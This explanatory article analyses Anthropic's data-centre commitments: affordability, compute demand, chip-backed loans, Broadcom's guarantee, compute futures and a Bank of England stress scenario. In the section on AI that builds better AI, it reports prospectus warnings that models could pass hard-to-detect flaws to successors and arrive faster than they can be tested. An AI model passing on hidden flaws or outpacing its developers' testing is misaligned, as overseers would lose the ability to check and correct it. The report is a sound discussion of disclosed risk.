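About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's data-centre commitments is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as finance, buildings or regulatory approval, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The remaining $682 billion or so, or 76%, is much harder to escape. The clearest cases are the minimum spending commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which total $276 billion. For instance, if Anthropic spends less than $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, it has to pay the difference, according to Mint's *Explained*. Broadcom's equipment leases add $161 billion that Anthropic can't cancel unless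 there is a default.

### Could Anthropic afford it?

Infobae reports that $69.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due within 12 months of the end of September 2026, and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion at an annual rate. Sales at that rate would fall about $2 billion short of the first year's commitments, even before Anthropic paid staff or commissions.

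A rough test is to suppose that revenue stays at $68 billion a year until the end of 2030. Tom's Hardware's figures imply that partner fees and marketing took about 19 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. After those costs, Anthropic would have about $234 billion from sales and $230 billion in cash, or $464 billion against $447.5 billion of commitments. Salaries and taxes could easily use up the difference, but Anthropic wouldn't be far short. If revenue halved immediately, Anthropic would be about $100 billion short. Giving notice in 2027 to cancel the SpaceX contract, which costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, could close most of that gap.

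Anthropic expects to do far better than this. According to a commentary in Observer, it forecasts revenue of $190–200 billion in 2028. If that forecast slipped by a year, revenue in 2028 might be about $100 billion, while commitments after September 2027 average about $116 billion a year. The company's cash could cover the shortfall, so a one-year delay would hurt but probably not bankrupt it, largely because it has just raised so much money.

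These tests cover only the first half of the commitments. The other half falls due between 2031 and 2045, when Anthropic will have spent much of its cash and some of the chips it rents will be old. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that slower growth could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default, because most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models while many of its costs are fixed.

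### AI that builds better AI

In its amended prospectus, Anthropic said it may soon reach its internal threshold of "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises TechCrunch's reporting. Anthropic had not identified any current model that had crossed the threshold, but it was still evaluating the data. It also admitted that it had sometimes been slow to notice when development sped up.

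thezvi reads "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, as Anthropic's core business plan, because Anthropic claims that rivals will beat it otherwise. The prospectus also covers the dangers. A model could pass on flaws to its successors that would be hard to detect, and new models could arrive faster than Anthropic can test them, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* explains.

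Anthropic's threshold is defined by the speed of research, not by revenue or growth, so crossing it could raise or lower the value of the company's chip contracts. Better methods could fill the chips with paying work, or better hardware could make them a burden. Anthropic leases Google-designed chips from Broadcom for five years, so it would have to keep paying for them even if a new chip made them obsolete in the third year. It also uses chips from Amazon, Nvidia and AMD, which gives it some protection if only one of the four families falls behind.

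Anthropic's contracts last much longer than its products stay current. More than 80% of its revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. To pay for compute in 2036, Anthropic will have to replace its best-selling models many times.

### Whether compute or demand limits revenue

Anthropic has responded to fears about idle chips by saying it doesn't have enough of them. Reuters reports that it told investors future demand would be "limited principally by the availability of compute". In the third quarter, it bought $5 billion of short-term computing because demand had outrun its capacity, at a much higher price than it pays under its long-term contracts. Its revenue per dollar of compute also rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

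This is good evidence of a shortage in 2026, but part of it was Anthropic's choice. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of the year. Most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic could have served more customers by doing less research, though its models might then have fallen behind.

Growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and compute may not be the only reason. thezvi blames weaker models relative to OpenAI's, and mentions claims that business is seasonally slow in those months. The commentator in *Observer* finds that many large companies have only a handful of AI agents and little ability to supervise more. He thinks Anthropic's revenue forecast is probably realistic, but doubts that customers will be ready on Anthropic's schedule.

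A compute shortage today doesn't show that there will be one in 2029. Anthropic and its rivals are signing contracts to end the shortage, and the largest payments fall due after the new chips arrive. The claim that compute limits revenue is therefore a strong argument for next year's contracts, but a much weaker one for contracts that run into the 2030s.

### Buying compute a year too early

In December 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that some companies were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks, and that a small error could end badly for them even if AI turned out as well as promised, according to Observer's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sounds Alarm on A.I. Firms’ ‘YOLO’ Spending* (2025). Data centres take years to build, so he had to decide then, or months earlier, how much compute to buy for the models of early 2027. He thought it almost impossible to buy exactly the right amount, as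 UDN's *Anthropic執行長承認：AI巨額支出存在巨大風險* reports.

In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he took the argument further, saying that a company could go bankrupt if the growth it buys compute for arrives a year late. For example, a company might have revenue of $60 billion and expect it to triple each year, to $180 billion and then $540 billion. It commits to $400 billion of compute for the second year. If growth stalls for one year and then resumes, revenue in the second year is only $180 billion, and the company is $220 billion short before paying salaries. Even if its forecast of what AI would eventually earn were exactly right, it would need lenders to rescue it just after it had missed its target.

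The faster a company expects to grow, the more a year's delay costs. If the same company had expected revenue to grow by 30% a year, a year's delay would have left second-year revenue at $78 billion instead of $101 billion. A company that buys too little compute may also lose customers to a rival, but it can usually survive that.

David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital argues that returns on AI spending now depend on AGI. Whether he is right depends on what counts as AGI. Suppose AI investment stays at $1 trillion a year from 2026 to 2028, with 60% spent on equipment that lasts five years and 40% on buildings and power that last twenty. To earn 8% a year, the owners need about $570 billion a year after running costs. If customers have to pay twice that to cover other companies' costs and profits as well, their spending must reach about $1.1 trillion a year, or 1% of world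 output.

That is about seventeen times Anthropic's current sales, and it is hard to imagine chatbots and programming assistants alone bringing in that much. AI would have to take on much more paid work quickly, but it wouldn't have to do most of the work people do or raise economic growth to near 30%. Cahn's argument is persuasive if AGI means AI that can do many whole jobs without help, but too strong if AGI means AI that can do nearly all of them.

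### Loans secured on chips

If a tenant stops paying, the loss may pass from the owner to a lender. In a chip-backed loan, the lender can seize and sell the chips if the borrower defaults. The borrower is often a new company that exists only to buy the chips and lease them to one tenant.

Suppose the owner of the 10,000 chips in the earlier example bought the equipment for $600 million, with $450 million of that borrowed at 8% and repayable in equal parts over five years, plus interest. Running costs are 50 cents per chip-hour. After two years, the owner has earned $438 million, paid the lender $245 million and kept $193 million, which is more than the $150 million it invested. Then the market price falls to 60 cents and the tenant goes bankrupt. Each chip now earns 10 cents an hour after running costs, or about $9 million a year in total, and the lender is still owed $270 million.

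The right to seize the chips protects the lender well against a badly run tenant in a healthy market, because another tenant will want the chips, but it gives little protection when every tenant is in trouble or the chips are obsolete. A lender can reduce this risk by shortening the loan, lending a smaller share of the cost, or keeping part of the early rent in reserve.

A third party can also guarantee the chips' value. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, another summary of Fortune's reporting, describes a $63 billion deal in which Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone finance a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom pays the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and what the equipment sells for. Its liability could reach about $43 billion.

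Suppose Anthropic defaults with $50 billion outstanding, of which Broadcom guarantees $36.25 billion. If the equipment sells for $10 billion, Broadcom pays $26.25 billion and the lenders lose $13.75 billion. If the equipment sells for $40 billion, Broadcom pays nothing and the lenders lose $10 billion. The lenders bear losses up to 27.5% of the debt and Broadcom bears the rest, so Broadcom insures the lenders against larger losses if its own chips become obsolete.

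This arrangement is sensible for a single default, since Broadcom knows the chips well. But a slump severe enough to bankrupt Anthropic would probably also cut Broadcom's sales, just when the lenders needed Broadcom to pay. Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes to cover lease payments, so Anthropic might owe money to the company that guarantees its lease. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA says Google's chips would be harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's, because fewer customers use them. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School warns that such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

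Amazon has several such links to Anthropic. Mint reports that Amazon has invested $13 billion in the company since 2023, still holds $6.2 billion of its convertible notes, and has agreed to provide up to $15 billion of finance as new capacity opens. If Anthropic failed, Amazon could lose money as a shareholder and lender, and lose a tenant that had promised it $110 billion.

### What compute futures can and can't fix

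A *future* is a contract that fixes a price today for something at a later date. With compute futures, the buyer and seller usually settle in cash the difference between the agreed price and a published index of rental prices. If a chip owner sells futures at $3 an hour and the index falls to 60 cents, the buyer pays the owner $2.40 for each hour covered. If the owner can also rent out the chips at the index price, it earns $3 an hour in total. A company that expects to rent chips can buy futures to protect itself against a rise in rental prices.

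A tenant with a fixed five-year contract can also sell futures, since a fall in price would hurt it. If the price doubled, the tenant would lose $3 an hour on the futures but would have chips worth $3 an hour more than it pays. But it would need cash to cover the futures loss immediately, and might wait years to earn it back from the chips.

Futures don't protect against everything that could go wrong:

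- An index might track a different chip. Because H200 rents rose much faster than H100 rents in 2026, an H100 owner who had sold H200 futures would have lost far more on them than it gained in rent.
- Futures pay according to price, not use. An owner whose chips stand empty loses the whole rent, even if the index hardly moves.
- Few buyers will fix a price for hours in 2031. An owner who keeps replacing one-year futures is protected against a sudden fall within the year, but each new contract starts from the lower price.
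- The other side has to be able to pay. An exchange reduces this risk by collecting cash deposits, while a private deal may not.

Futures are therefore most useful for the next year or two, and for widely used standard chips. When a chip becomes obsolete, they can transfer the loss to somebody else but can't remove it.

### The Bank of England's scenario

In its July 2026 report, the Bank of England considered what might happen if many of these investments went wrong together. It called the pace of AI investment historically unprecedented and said that AI companies' increasingly complex and opaque debts could increase the risks to financial stability. It also modelled a sharp fall in AI shares, which disappointing productivity or profits at technology companies might cause. The fall reduced UK GDP by as much as 2.2 percentage points in the model, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing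 financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026).

Reporter.gr's *Τράπεζα της Αγγλίας* attributes about 36% of the effect, or 0.8 percentage points, to falling share prices and almost half to turmoil in bond markets. The July report helps to explain the size of the bond effect. Investors expect AI to raise growth and so help governments repay their debts, as the Bank of England noted, and a few heavily indebted hedge funds hold large positions in government bonds. If AI disappointed, governments could look less creditworthy just when those funds had to sell. Borrowing costs could then rise even for people who had never owned AI shares.

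The scenario shows how bad a correction could be but doesn't estimate its probability. The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns* reports that in September the Bank warned of a "sharper correction" than July's fall in AI shares. Investors who had borrowed to buy shares made July's fall worse by selling, but the fall didn't spread to core markets.

By the November report, hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments had passed $4 trillion, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*. Off-balance-sheet commitments are promises that don't yet count as debt in a company's accounts, such as some leases that haven't started and guarantees of another company's loan. The total is more than five times what the four biggest spenders plan to invest in 2026, but many of the payments aren't due for years. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure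 amplifies global market risks* (2026) quotes the Bank's warning that these arrangements could come under strain if investors began to expect less revenue from AI. Some private credit funds had already become choosier about lending to data centres.

The fall in shares that month was a partial test of the July scenario. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion of value in a week, before recovering some of it. Hedge funds again amplified the fall by reducing their borrowing, but the Bank found only limited effects on other markets. So AI shares can fall a long way without causing the bond turmoil that did almost half the damage in the scenario. The Bank still thinks a more severe shock could force investors to sell government bonds to cover their losses. The tenants also kept paying their rent in November, so the fall didn't test what would happen if a company with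 Anthropic's commitments stopped paying.
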